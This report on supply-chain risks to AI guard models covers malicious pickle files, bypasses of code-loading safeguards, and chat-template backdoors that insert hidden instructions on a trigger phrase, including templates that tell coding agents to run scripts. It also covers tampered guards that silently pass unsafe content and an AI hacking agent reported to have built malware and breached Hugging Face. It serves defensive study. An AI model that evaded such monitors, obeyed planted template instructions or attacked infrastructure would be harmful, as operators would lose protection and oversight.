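# Supply-chain risks to AI guard models

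## What a guard model is made of

A guard model is an AI model that reads the inputs or outputs of another AI system and returns a safety verdict. Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and similar products use guard models to stop harmful requests before they reach the main model, and harmful answers before they reach the user. Many download a guard instead of training their own. The guard's supply chain is everything it is made from or passes through on the way to their servers: training data, the older model it is built on, the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), software packages, hosting and updates. Someone who tampers with any of these can use the guard to attack the system it is meant to protect.

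### One request, two checks

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes two points at which a guard can check a request. An input guard classifies the user's prompt before the main model sees it, looking for abuse, attempts to extract personal data, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make the main model break its rules. If the prompt passes, the main model writes its answer, and an output guard checks that answer before the user sees it. The output check is there because a harmless prompt can still produce a harmful result, such as an image that the main model shouldn't have drawn. Some products run only one of the checks. Others use a single guard for both, so one bad download affects both checks.

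The guard returns a label or a score but does not block anything itself. Other software, often a gateway, acts on that result. A gateway is a server that all requests to the model pass through.

Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a typical guard. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, it has 12 billion parameters, takes text and images, and answers "safe" or "unsafe" with a list of the categories violated. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, has a narrower job. It marks eight categories of personal data in a text, including account numbers and passwords, so that the data can be masked. Shieldstral, released on 4 August and described in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), answers a yes/no question that the operator writes. In October, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) presented a newer, small guard, PolicyLM-1.7B, in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing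 Open Safety Models*. Older guards remain in use. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, updated in August 2026, names Llama Guard 3 as the model behind the company's guardrail product.

### The parts, and what each contributes to the verdict

**Base model.** A guard usually starts as a general-purpose language model. Llama Guard 4 is a cut-down and retrained Llama 4 Scout, according to project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's description that a third party posted with the model. A guard can also be built on another guard. Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha* is built on Qwen3Guard, so its users depend on Astroware, the makers of Qwen3Guard, and whatever went into the model Qwen3Guard was built on.

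**Fine-tuned weights.** Further training on labelled examples turns the base model into a classifier. Mistral trained one version of Shieldstral on public data and another on generated data, then merged both with a general instruction-following model. The examples have suppliers too. For the guard in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), models from several companies wrote some of the training prompts and responses, and two of those models also helped label part of the resulting data. Weights can also change after release, because people compress them to fit smaller machines. The publisher of *Shieldstral 1.0 3B INT4*, one such compressed copy, warns that the score "can tip a borderline verdict", so some verdicts may differ from the original model's even without an attack.

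**Tokenizer.** The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the numbered pieces that a model processes. If the numbering changes, the model receives a different input for the same sentence. The tokenizer also affects how Shieldstral's output is read, because the verdict is a token. The sample code in Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* uses the tokenizer to find "yes" and "no" among the model's twenty most likely next tokens.

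**Configuration files** are small text files that record the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. Software needs them to assemble the weights into a working model.

The **chat template** is a small script that arranges each conversation into the form the model saw in training. It can also contain the question that the model answers. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard* explains that this guard's template contains the classifier instruction, and that adding an assistant's reply switches the guard from judging the prompt to judging the reply. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard on a specific conversation format, and Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* warns that without this format the model "will not work correctly".

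**Policy text.** Older guards are trained to detect a fixed list of harms. Several recent ones, including the models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, apply a policy that the operator supplies with each request. Changing the policy can reverse a verdict even when the weights stay the same. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks which dietary supplements might lower cholesterol. The guard classifies this as unsafe under its default policy but safe under a custom policy that allows general health advice.

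**Threshold.** Where a guard returns a score, the threshold is the score above which the output counts as a flag. Shieldstral computes its score from the model's raw values for the two possible answers, z_yes and z_no:

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

The score lies between 0 and 1, and the default threshold is 0.5. In Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, a request for a scary story about monsters, judged for a children's platform, scores 0.531, so it is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.7. Not every guard has a threshold to set. Mozilla.ai's connector for *Llama Guard*, for example, returns a label without a score.

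The **library** is the software that loads all these files and does the arithmetic. Mistral asks for version 0.26.0 or later of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, while NVIDIA asks for version 0.20.2 or earlier. An operator who runs both guards as instructed therefore needs two installations of vLLM, with two sets of dependencies to maintain.

### From the maker to the running server

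Most open guards are distributed through model hubs, public sites that host models for download, and the most important hub for this report is Hugging Face. Each model there has a repository, a versioned folder that holds its files. Every saved change to the folder is a commit, and each commit has a hash, a string of characters computed from the contents. In practice, changing even one byte of a file changes the hash, so the hash identifies one exact state of the repository, called a revision. The OpenGuardrails repository, for example, holds about 10 gigabytes and showed seven commits, the latest with a hash beginning 622cd58.

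*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), separates three roles. Producers make models, distributors such as Hugging Face store and share them, and consumers use them. One company can hold more than one role. NVIDIA was a consumer when it took a base model from Google and a producer when it published the guard model it had built from that base. The parts of that guard reach an operator's server as follows.

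| Part | Who makes it | How it reaches the server |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Google (Gemma-3-4B-it) | Already merged into NVIDIA's weights |
| Fine-tuned weights | NVIDIA | Download from the guard's repository on Hugging Face |
| Tokenizer and configuration | Google, with any changes by NVIDIA | Same repository |
| Chat template | NVIDIA | Same repository; the operator's software fills it in for each request |
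| Policy text | NVIDIA for the default, the operator for a custom policy | Default with the model; custom policy with each request |
| Threshold | None, since this guard returns labels (for Shieldstral, the operator, starting from Mistral's 0.5) | The operator's own code |
| Library | Open-source projects such as vLLM and Transformers | Separate download from a package index |

A commit hash covers only the files in the repository. It doesn't cover the library, a custom policy or the threshold, so two operators can run the same commit of the same guard and get different verdicts. An operator who checks only the weights can also miss changes to the smaller files in the repository. CoSAI recommends a single manifest that lists the hash of every file in the model, which the consumer compares with hashes recomputed from the files on disk. A match proves that the files are the ones on the list,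 but not that they were trustworthy when somebody made the list. The cryptographic signatures that can protect the manifest have the same limit.

Operators can also get a guard as a container, a package that bundles a model with the software around it. NVIDIA's *nemotron-3.5-content-safety* is the same guard in this form. The operator doesn't have to match versions, and has to trust whoever built the container instead of several suppliers. With a hosted service, the customer never handles the files. Microsoft, for example, runs prompts and answers through a set of its own classifiers on its Azure cloud, and only Microsoft can inspect the supply chain behind them.

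### Three kinds of harm

**Code runs on the guard's host.** Some parts of a guard are programs or can contain them. A tampered library runs with whatever access the guard's server has. So can code hidden in a weight file saved as pickle, an older format that can run code when software opens the file. The attacker may then read traffic, steal passwords stored on the machine or move on to other machines. The guard's verdicts can remain correct, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the intrusion.

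Even without malicious code, a change to any of the guard's weights, tokenizer, template, policy or threshold can make it give wrong verdicts while it otherwise runs normally. The change can cause more false negatives, where the guard passes unsafe content as safe, or more false positives, where it flags safe content.

Every guard starts out missing some harmful content and flagging some harmless content. To estimate false positives, NVIDIA ran its guard on three collections of ordinary images and questions, all of which it assumed to be safe. The guard flagged 3%, 6% and 0.1% of the items in them, respectively. At a 3% rate, a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would refuse 3,000 of them. How many misses to accept to reduce these refusals depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat service can tolerate a few misses to avoid interrupting harmless conversations,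 whereas a child-safety tool should accept more false positives.

**The guard becomes unavailable.** A corrupted file or an incompatible update can stop a guard from starting, and overload can make a working one unavailable. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) points out that companies often give the guard a fraction of the main model's computing capacity, so it falls behind first when traffic surges. The surrounding software must then either block unchecked requests (failing closed) or let them through (failing open).

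Products differ on whether they block requests when the guard fails (failing closed) or let them through (failing open), and in some products this depends on the settings. Cloudflare blocks the request if the operator has set at least one category of harm to "block". If the setting is "flag", the request goes ahead unchecked. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, which covers the connection between a popular gateway and an outside guard, gives failing closed as the default. TrueFoundry's *Guardrails Overview* gave failing open as the default for another gateway, to keep the application running when a guard provider has problems. Later TrueFoundry documentation offers three settings, only one of which blocks requests when the guard fails, and advises customers to adopt that one last.

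Whether the system fails open or closed determines what an attacker gains by crashing the guard. If it fails open, the crash switches off the check, and users may notice nothing. If it fails closed, the crash takes the whole product offline, which is disruptive but at least obvious. An operator who has never looked at this setting has accepted the default.

### Why a compromised guard is a special case

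Much of the software in an AI product would be dangerous if an attacker controlled it, but a guard combines three properties, and most other components have at most one of them. Antivirus software is probably the closest comparison.

When the guard returns "safe", the gateway forwards the request, and there may be no later check of its content. A broken guard removes a layer of protection that the operator is counting on, but it does not guarantee a harmful answer, because the main model can still refuse a harmful request through its own training.

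An input guard also receives every prompt in full, including prompts that never reach the main model. A privacy filter is the extreme case, since it is meant to receive text that still contains names, account numbers and passwords. An attacker who can run code on the filter's machine can read the unmasked text.

Finally, a guard's false negatives are hard to notice. A false positive tends to draw a complaint from the user whose harmless request was refused, but a false negative is logged as "safe", just like a request that really was safe. CoSAI similarly notes that compromised models in general often fail in subtle ways that take continuous monitoring to find. Such failures are harder to find in a guard, because the guard is often the system doing the monitoring.

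Tampering is also hard to notice because untampered guards miss attacks too. *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) tested five versions of Llama Guard on 100 hostile prompts and found that they caught between 7% and 76%. These figures are weak evidence of how good the guards are, because the test was small, used the same generic question for every model, and included kinds of attack that Llama Guard's categories were not designed for. But they do show how much detection rates can vary among untampered guards from the same family on one test. Operators who never measure the detection rate have no reason to suspect tampering, and those who find a low rate have several innocent explanations to consider before suspecting the supply chain.

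## Model files that run code when loaded

Malicious code in a guard model's files can run as soon as the server loads the model, with the same permissions as the program that loads it. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* lists cloud credentials, API tokens and SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) among the things such code could expose.

A repository can hold executable code in weights saved as pickle, in Python files that define a custom model, and in its chat template. Each needs its own safeguard, so an operator who has dealt with one may still be exposed to the others.

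### Why opening a pickle can run code

A running Python program keeps its data in objects. These can be simple, such as numbers and lists, or belong to types a programmer has defined, such as a layer of a neural network. Pickle is Python's built-in way to write objects to a file and rebuild them later.

Loading a pickle file can be dangerous because of how Python rebuilds the objects stored in it. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, the file contains the names of the functions and classes it uses, but not their code. For an object that needs special treatment, the file can name a function and list the arguments to pass to it. When a program loads the file, Python imports the function, calls it, and uses the result as the rebuilt object. In a legitimate model file, the function might arrange a list of numbers into a table of the right shape. But by default Python imports any function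 the file names, and some of Python's built-in functions run operating-system commands, so a malicious file can use them to run commands on the computer that loads it.

Code in a pickle file can run while the file is still loading, so checking afterwards whether the file contains a sensible model is too late. Python's documentation advises unpickling only trusted data and contrasts pickle with JSON, a text format limited to basic types such as numbers, text and lists. Reading an untrusted JSON file does not in itself let the file run code. *pyscg-0023*, part of a secure-coding guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, recommends pickle only where a design leaves no text-based alternative.

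Model weights came to be stored in pickle format because PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running models, saves files with pickle by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), a saved model is a ZIP archive. The numbers are normally in separate files inside it, and one pickle describes how to put them together. Almost all of a ten-gigabyte download may therefore be plain numbers, with the risk confined to the pickle, a small part that few people would think to inspect.

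### Loading only the numbers

The safetensors format has no way to run code when a file is loaded. A file contains a description of each tensor (a table of numbers, such as one layer's weights) followed by the numbers themselves, so the loader has no function names to look up. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) points out that the loader also refuses a file whose declared tensors do not fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot attach a program to the end.

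PyTorch's `weights_only` setting keeps the pickle format but limits what a file can do when loaded. With it on, the loader calls only the functions it needs to rebuild ordinary tensors and a few basic types, and it cannot import anything else. If the file names another function, loading stops with an error. The setting has been on by default since version 2.6.

According to PyTorch, restricted loading does not protect against denial of service, so a file may still be able to crash or stall the program that opens it. This matters most where the gateway fails open. PyTorch's maintainers also try to prevent memory corruption, in which a malformed file makes a program overwrite memory it shouldn't, but they do not guarantee that they have prevented all of it. Attackers can sometimes use memory corruption to run code.

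A more ordinary weakness is that people can turn the restriction off. When PyTorch refuses a file, its error message suggests either loading the file without the restriction or adding the refused function to the permitted list. The message includes a warning to do this only for a trusted source, but an engineer whose guard won't start has a strong incentive to try it anyway. For some old files, which hold a whole model object instead of only its weights, PyTorch recommends unrestricted loading. An operator who cannot edit a guard's loading code can set an environment variable, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which imposes the restriction even where the code specifies unrestricted loading. A similarly named variable switches off the default restriction, so operators may want to check which of the two a server has inherited.

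### Custom code, and a permission that failed

Some models use an architecture that the standard libraries do not include. Their repositories define it in Python files, which run when the model is loaded. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, has a setting called `trust_remote_code` that controls whether this code can run. When it is false, the library should refuse to run the code. A news article reposted on longform.social says that the setting exists because attackers had abused custom code.

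Once the user grants the permission, the publisher's code can do anything that the loading process can do. Safetensors offers no protection because the code is in a different file. A request for the permission is not suspicious in itself, because honest publishers of unusual models have to make one, and attackers can copy their wording. Some attackers avoid the setting by giving users a script to run themselves. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that came with a loader script, which downloaded password-stealing software.

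Keeping the setting at false is still good advice, but in June and July 2026 researchers disclosed several flaws that made it ineffective.

The most serious flaw for guard models was in Transformers. On 4 June the company Pluto Security disclosed that a malicious entry in a model's configuration file could run code during a routine load, even with `trust_remote_code` set to false. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) notes that the flaw affected organisations that had followed Hugging Face's security guidance. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, the library downloaded Python code from the attacker's repository and ran it with all the user's privileges, and the victim saw nothing unusual.

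According to Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* on longform.social, the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0, released on 3 March, but the article says the company didn't announce the fix. For three months, operators who upgrade only for announced security problems had no reason to upgrade. The article reports 7 to 8 million weekly downloads of vulnerable versions, around a quarter of all weekly installations. Automated systems may download the same package many times a day, so the figure isn't a count of exposed servers, but it does show how slowly a fix can spread.

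*CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a different flaw in Transformers 5.2.0. It affected LightGlue models, which match points between images. When loading one, the library used the `trust_remote_code` value from the repository's configuration file instead of the user's, so a publisher could allow its own code to run even when the user had refused.

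Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, has about seven million downloads a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that on 27 July Zafran Security published three high-severity flaws in the library, all of which bypassed the same safeguard. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* (2026) explains that the library ran its check during the download step instead of when it loads code. A text guard doesn't need Diffusers, but a company that generates images may well have it installed on the same machine.

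In all of these cases, researchers showed what a malicious repository could have done, but not that anyone was attacked this way. Zafran blames a common habit of treating files from AI repositories as passive data, even though configuration files and loaders can lead to running code. The design is also weak because the library that loads the untrusted files is the one that enforces the user's refusal to run their code. If its check fails, nothing else in the loading program stops the code.

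### Chat templates

A chat template runs at every request, while a pickle runs its functions only once, when a program opens it. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops. An attacker can use a template against a system in two different ways.

An attacker may write a template that tries to escape from Jinja2 and run commands on the server. The usual defence is a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps the template away from the rest of the machine. In 2024 researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a program for running models locally, rendered templates without one. Transformers uses a sandbox, but some inference servers still render templates with plain Jinja2, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An operator should check whether the guard's server renders templates in a sandbox.

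A sandbox does not stop a template from adding malicious instructions to the text the model reads, because adding text is a template's normal function. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) left the model weights unchanged and modified only the templates, which inserted a hidden instruction when the user's message contained a chosen phrase and otherwise behaved like the originals. Across eighteen models from seven families, the phrase cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, it made models include links chosen by the attacker, with success rates above 80%. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the phrase was absent, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

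These experiments measured factual answers, planted links and the behaviour of AI agents, but not safety verdicts. A guard trained only to answer "safe" or "unsafe" may follow inserted instructions less readily than a general assistant does. However, the template of a guard such as Qwen3Guard contains the instruction that defines what the model classifies, so someone who can rewrite that instruction may not need the guard to obey anything unusual.

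A tampered template in the main model also gets past an input guard, because the template adds its text after the guard has checked the input. Fogel and colleagues conclude that defences at the input cannot address this kind of attack. An output guard may still catch the harmful answer.

Repositories with safetensors weights keep the template in a separate text file, which anyone can read. GGUF, a format popular for running models on small machines, packs the weights, tokenizer, configuration and template into a single file. Model makers typically release full-size weights and leave volunteers to produce the compressed GGUF copies, so an operator who downloads one is also trusting the volunteer's template. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories, but only 3,130 distinct templates among them. Most templates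 are evidently copies of one another, so defenders can feasibly compare a downloaded template with the maker's original and investigate any difference.

### What attackers have put on the hub

The public record goes back to 2024, when the security company JFrog reported roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that could run malicious code on a user's machine. The "backdoor" in the title of JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* means hidden access to the victim's computer, whereas elsewhere in this report the word means hidden behaviour that a model has learned.

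In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, described two models that Hugging Face's scanning had missed. Both were pickle files saved with PyTorch. heise online's *Hugging Face* says they opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the infected machine. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* calls it a web shell, but the effect is much the same. ReversingLabs had reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January, and the hub quickly removed them and improved its scanner. Karlo Zanki, who analysed the models, thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack.

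Two larger discoveries came within days of each other in November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's account of a JFrog report, a new account published what looked like a small Llama model on 24 November. Its files contained three versions of a program for stealing credentials: custom code, pickles, and a template that tried to escape its sandbox. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had created it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. From these secrets, which included an API key, a database password and a task list, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the model had been created and tested by ARTEX, an AI agent built for attacking computer systems and running on GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

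Five hours later the account returned under another name with a second model. This one had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Safe settings would have stopped much of this. PyTorch's restricted loading blocks the pickles, and the sandbox in Transformers blocks the template. The custom code needed the user's permission to run. But code in the second model searched for the storage folders and database settings of what appears to be a particular model-serving platform, and a company that serves its own guard may run a similar one.

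Düzgün, writing for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two publishers. Two of the models carried a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The program did nothing by itself, since software that runs GGUF models ignores the part of the file where it was hidden. Some days after uploading the models, the publisher rewrote their templates so that the models' answers would include a request to run a command that started the program. The other three models had templates aimed at coding agents. When a certain phrase appeared, the template added an instruction for the agent to download and run a script.

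The five models had 2,428 downloads in total. The report's title refers to these as "victims", but Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and a download does not show that anyone ran the command. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). A file with the same hash as one of the malicious files was still available that day from Ollama, another service that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. Removing a model from a hub also does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

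About 180,000 repositories contained GGUF files in April, so the five malicious models the scan found amount to about one in 36,000. Dividing by all 3.27 million repositories gives about one in 650,000, but this understates the risk for someone choosing a compressed model, because the scan was looking for malicious GGUF files. Even one in 36,000 is a minimum, because a scan finds only what its author knew to look for and misses repositories the hub has already disabled, such as JFrog's 13, which were taken down two days earlier.

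None of the models in these four cases was presented as a guard, but guards come from the same hub, in the same formats, and load through the same libraries. An operator is much less likely to get a malicious model from a well-known maker's repository than from an unknown account, provided the hub delivers what the maker uploaded. An autonomous AI agent system cast some doubt on that assumption in July 2026, when it broke into Hugging Face's own infrastructure. The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or its software supply chain, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

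### What scanners look for

A scanner examines a model's files without loading the model. For a pickle, it can list the functions the file references and look for dangerous ones. Hugging Face runs Picklescan and, since October 2024, has also shown results from Guardian, a scanner that covers many more formats and is made by the security company Protect AI.

When ReversingLabs examined Picklescan, the tool marked a file as unsafe if it used a function on a blacklist. CyberScoop reports that Zanki told readers such lists cannot keep up as threats change. PyTorch's restricted loading instead refuses any function that is not on a list of permitted ones. This rejects some harmless files, but it can stop attacks that nobody has seen before.

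A scanner must also predict what the loading software will do with a file, and the prediction can be wrong. PyTorch acknowledges a version of this problem in its tool for listing which functions in a model file restricted loading would refuse. The tool reads the file without running it, so it can miss types created only during loading.

Many scanners look only for code, so they can miss an instruction inserted into a template, where text is expected. Fogel and colleagues found that their poisoned templates passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face.

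A scanner's warning, like a clean result, is inconclusive. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each flagged model had its own repository, nearly 4% of repositories contained one. But Guardian treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", so a researcher who saved an unusual model in an old format can get the same flag as an attacker. A year earlier, JFrog had counted around 100 malicious models. The two companies used different methods at different times, so their figures can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, but the gap suggests that most flagged models are harmless.

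An operator choosing a guard can probably still reject every one that a scanner flags, because there are enough open guards to choose from. A hub with millions of models could not reasonably delete everything flagged as suspicious.

A clean result also covers only one revision of a model. Protect AI's *enguard / tiny-guard-nvidia-content-safety-prompt-minishlab_potion_base_32m* (2025), the public scan page of a small guard model, shows the result "Safe" and the time of the last scan, 29 October 2025. The page's address contains one commit hash, so the result would not cover a file the publisher changed the next day. The publisher of the two trojan-carrying models in Düzgün's scan made this kind of change, rewriting the templates days after uploading the models.

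A scan can go out of date even if the files don't change. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Protect AI added four new detection modules and received more than 200 reports of weaknesses in model files, so a file that passed at the start of that period might not have passed at the end. The scan page also has a heading for "Backdoor Threats", which could give the false impression that the scan covers every kind of backdoor. Protect AI says its scanner looks for "architectural" backdoors, which are built into a model's structure. A backdoor learned in training is spread through the values of the weights and may leave no structural trace.

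### Loading a guard safely

The simplest defence is to choose a guard with safetensors weights and a standard design, which needs neither pickle nor custom code. If only a pickle is available, the operator can convert it to safetensors once, in an isolated environment, and delete the original. If the guard needs custom code, someone should read the code first and make sure the server loads exactly that version. ThreatRoundup gives similar advice.

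The library version matters as much as the settings. Transformers should be at version 5.3.0 or later, which includes the fix for the flaw Pluto Security disclosed. Upgrading can conflict with a guard's own requirements. NVIDIA's guard, for example, sets a maximum vLLM version. An operator who stays on an old version of a library for compatibility is left with any flaws in that version.

Because any of these protections can fail, the guard should load and run in an isolated process, such as a container, with no credentials and no network access except a local connection to the gateway. This is easier for a guard than for most AI software because, once its files are on disk, a guard has no reason to contact the internet or log in to anything. A separate job can download the files. That job may hold a password for the hub, but it never opens the model files, so code inside them can't run there.

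JFrog's November case shows why it is useful both to isolate the process that loads a model and to restrict its outside connections. The malicious code collected passwords and keys from the server's environment, including a token for the system that manages its containers. An isolated process would have held none of these. The code then sent them to a repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that blocks only suspicious addresses would have allowed this, because model servers often contact Hugging Face for legitimate reasons. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it. If a guard model's files are already on the server, blocking all outside connections is simpler and also stops the code from sending users' prompts to the attacker.

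Isolation limits theft and keeps an intruder from spreading to other machines, but malicious code inside the process can still crash the guard or change its verdicts. The gateway can reduce the danger from crashes by failing closed. It should also accept only the answers it expects, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and treat anything else as a failure. If a guard's template made it print commands, as with the models in Düzgün's scan, the output would then cause a noticeable error instead of reaching someone who might follow it.

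These measures don't address what the weights have learned. If a guard has been trained to pass every message that contains a certain phrase, its safetensors file still holds only numbers. PyTorch and Transformers load it without errors, no unwanted code runs, and the isolated process returns "safe" for those messages in the expected format.

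## Fake publishers and hijacked accounts

An operator can take every precaution when loading a guard and still load one that is not authentic, meaning that it does not come from the party whose name it carries. Authenticity does not guarantee a good guard, but without it, the named party's test results, documentation and reputation are no evidence of how the guard will behave.

On Hugging Face, a model's full name is the publisher's account name, a slash, and the model's own name. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, uses a single project name. A program that asks for a model or package by name receives whatever the site currently holds under that name. An attacker can exploit this by registering a similar name, taking over a name its owner has given up, stealing the real publisher's credentials, or breaking into the site.

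Criminals have used a lookalike name and stolen credentials to target people looking for software to guard AI systems. Security researchers have shown that attackers can take over abandoned names. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

### A lookalike name

An impostor of OpenAI's Privacy Filter appeared only a few weeks after the original was released. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malicious code in the impostor's repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The account name resembles gpt-oss, the name OpenAI uses for its open language models. The impostor had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The only change was an instruction to download the repository and run a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows computers.

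The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads (nearly four a second) and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, and its evidence about the likes is good. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Some real people choose names like these, but it is very unlikely that 657 out of 667 would.

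HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads. Some may have come from real people, especially once the repository topped a list that people use to find new models. The number of victims is unknown, since only people who also ran the script on Windows were affected.

HiddenLayer found more repositories through the suspicious accounts. Some of these accounts also followed one called anthfu, which had uploaded six models on 24 April with nearly the same script. The six took their names from popular families of general-purpose models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and none was named after a guard. HiddenLayer also found that the attackers used the same server as an earlier campaign, which had involved a lookalike package on npm, the main index of JavaScript software, and it thinks the two campaigns may be linked. These findings suggest that the attackers picked Privacy Filter because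 it was new and in demand, and that they had no particular interest in guards.

The attack harmed victims by running code on their machines, which were more likely to be developers' own computers than servers running a guard model. The attackers could still have reached such servers, because the software looked for cloud tokens and SSH keys along with browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer does not mention any changed verdicts, and there may have been none to change, because the model inside the script was a dummy that printed fake training output.

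Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advises people who ran the script to wipe the machine rather than try to clean it, and not to log in to anything from it until they have. They should also end their open browser sessions, because a thief with a stolen session cookie may be able to get into an account without the password or second login step.

### A reused name

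A careful reader could have spotted the fake Privacy Filter by its publisher's name, which was wrong. Checking the name doesn't help when an attacker takes over an abandoned one, because the name is correct.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers in Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe in *Model Namespace Reuse* how attackers could reuse deleted account names on Hugging Face. When a publisher deleted its account, Hugging Face made the account name available again. Anyone could register it and upload a model under the old model's name. Programs that still contained the old name would then download the new model.

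How much warning users get depends on what the publisher did before leaving. If it only deleted the account, requests for the model fail, and a guard that downloads its files at startup will not start. This is a nuisance, but the operator learns that something has changed.

If a publisher transfers its models to another account, perhaps because another company has bought the publisher, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one so that customers' systems keep running. This works for most transfers, so operators have no reason to update the name in their code. The redirect still works if the publisher later deletes the old account. But if a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model name, that model takes priority over the redirect, and operators who haven't updated their code begin to receive the stranger's model.

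Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps, and a green check mark showed which ones Google had verified as deployable. Several of the verified models came from publishers that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded their own model, labeled "text classification", which is broadly the task a guard performs. When Vertex AI deployed the model, code in it gave them access to the container where it ran. The check mark showed that a model would run on Google's platform, but a customer could easily have thought it also confirmed who had published the model.

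The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model. They describe this as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. On Google's platform, the container had limited scope. They removed the malicious code after both tests.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose publishers' accounts have disappeared, and blocks their deployment. This should catch most cases, but it could still miss a name that someone re-registers between scans, because the account would exist again by the next one. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no specific fix by either, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained.

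They then searched open-source projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and found thousands, some of them well known, that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. The names appeared in default settings, documentation and example notebooks as well as in the main code, so people can depend on an abandoned name without ever having seen it. Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site, also offered several such models. If a safety framework used one of these names for its default classifier, everyone who kept the default would be exposed to the same risk.

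The tests produced only one of the three harms, code running on the host, and Saraf and Balassiano report no real attack. A reused name could also cause the other two. After an account is deleted and before someone re-registers it, a guard that depends on it may be unavailable. A stranger could also upload a working copy of the guard with altered weights. This copy would run no unwanted code but could give wrong verdicts for months. The researchers did not test this or need to, since an attacker who controls the name can supply any files.

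They advise companies to pin each model to an exact revision, keep a copy in storage they control, and search their own code for names that someone else could claim. The search takes the least work for a company with few models, and it needs repeating because a name that is owned today may be unclaimed next year.

### A real publisher's stolen credentials

The company Guardrails AI makes `guardrails-ai`, a Python library that checks the inputs and outputs of language models. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version to the library's real PyPI project, using the next version number in sequence, 0.10.1.

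Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, which draws on the project's own security advisory, traces the compromise to an employee's stolen GitHub access token. Such a token lets a program act on GitHub as the person it belongs to. The attacker used it to start automated jobs in the company's repositories. These jobs exposed the company's PyPI publishing credentials, which allowed the attacker to publish software in the company's name.

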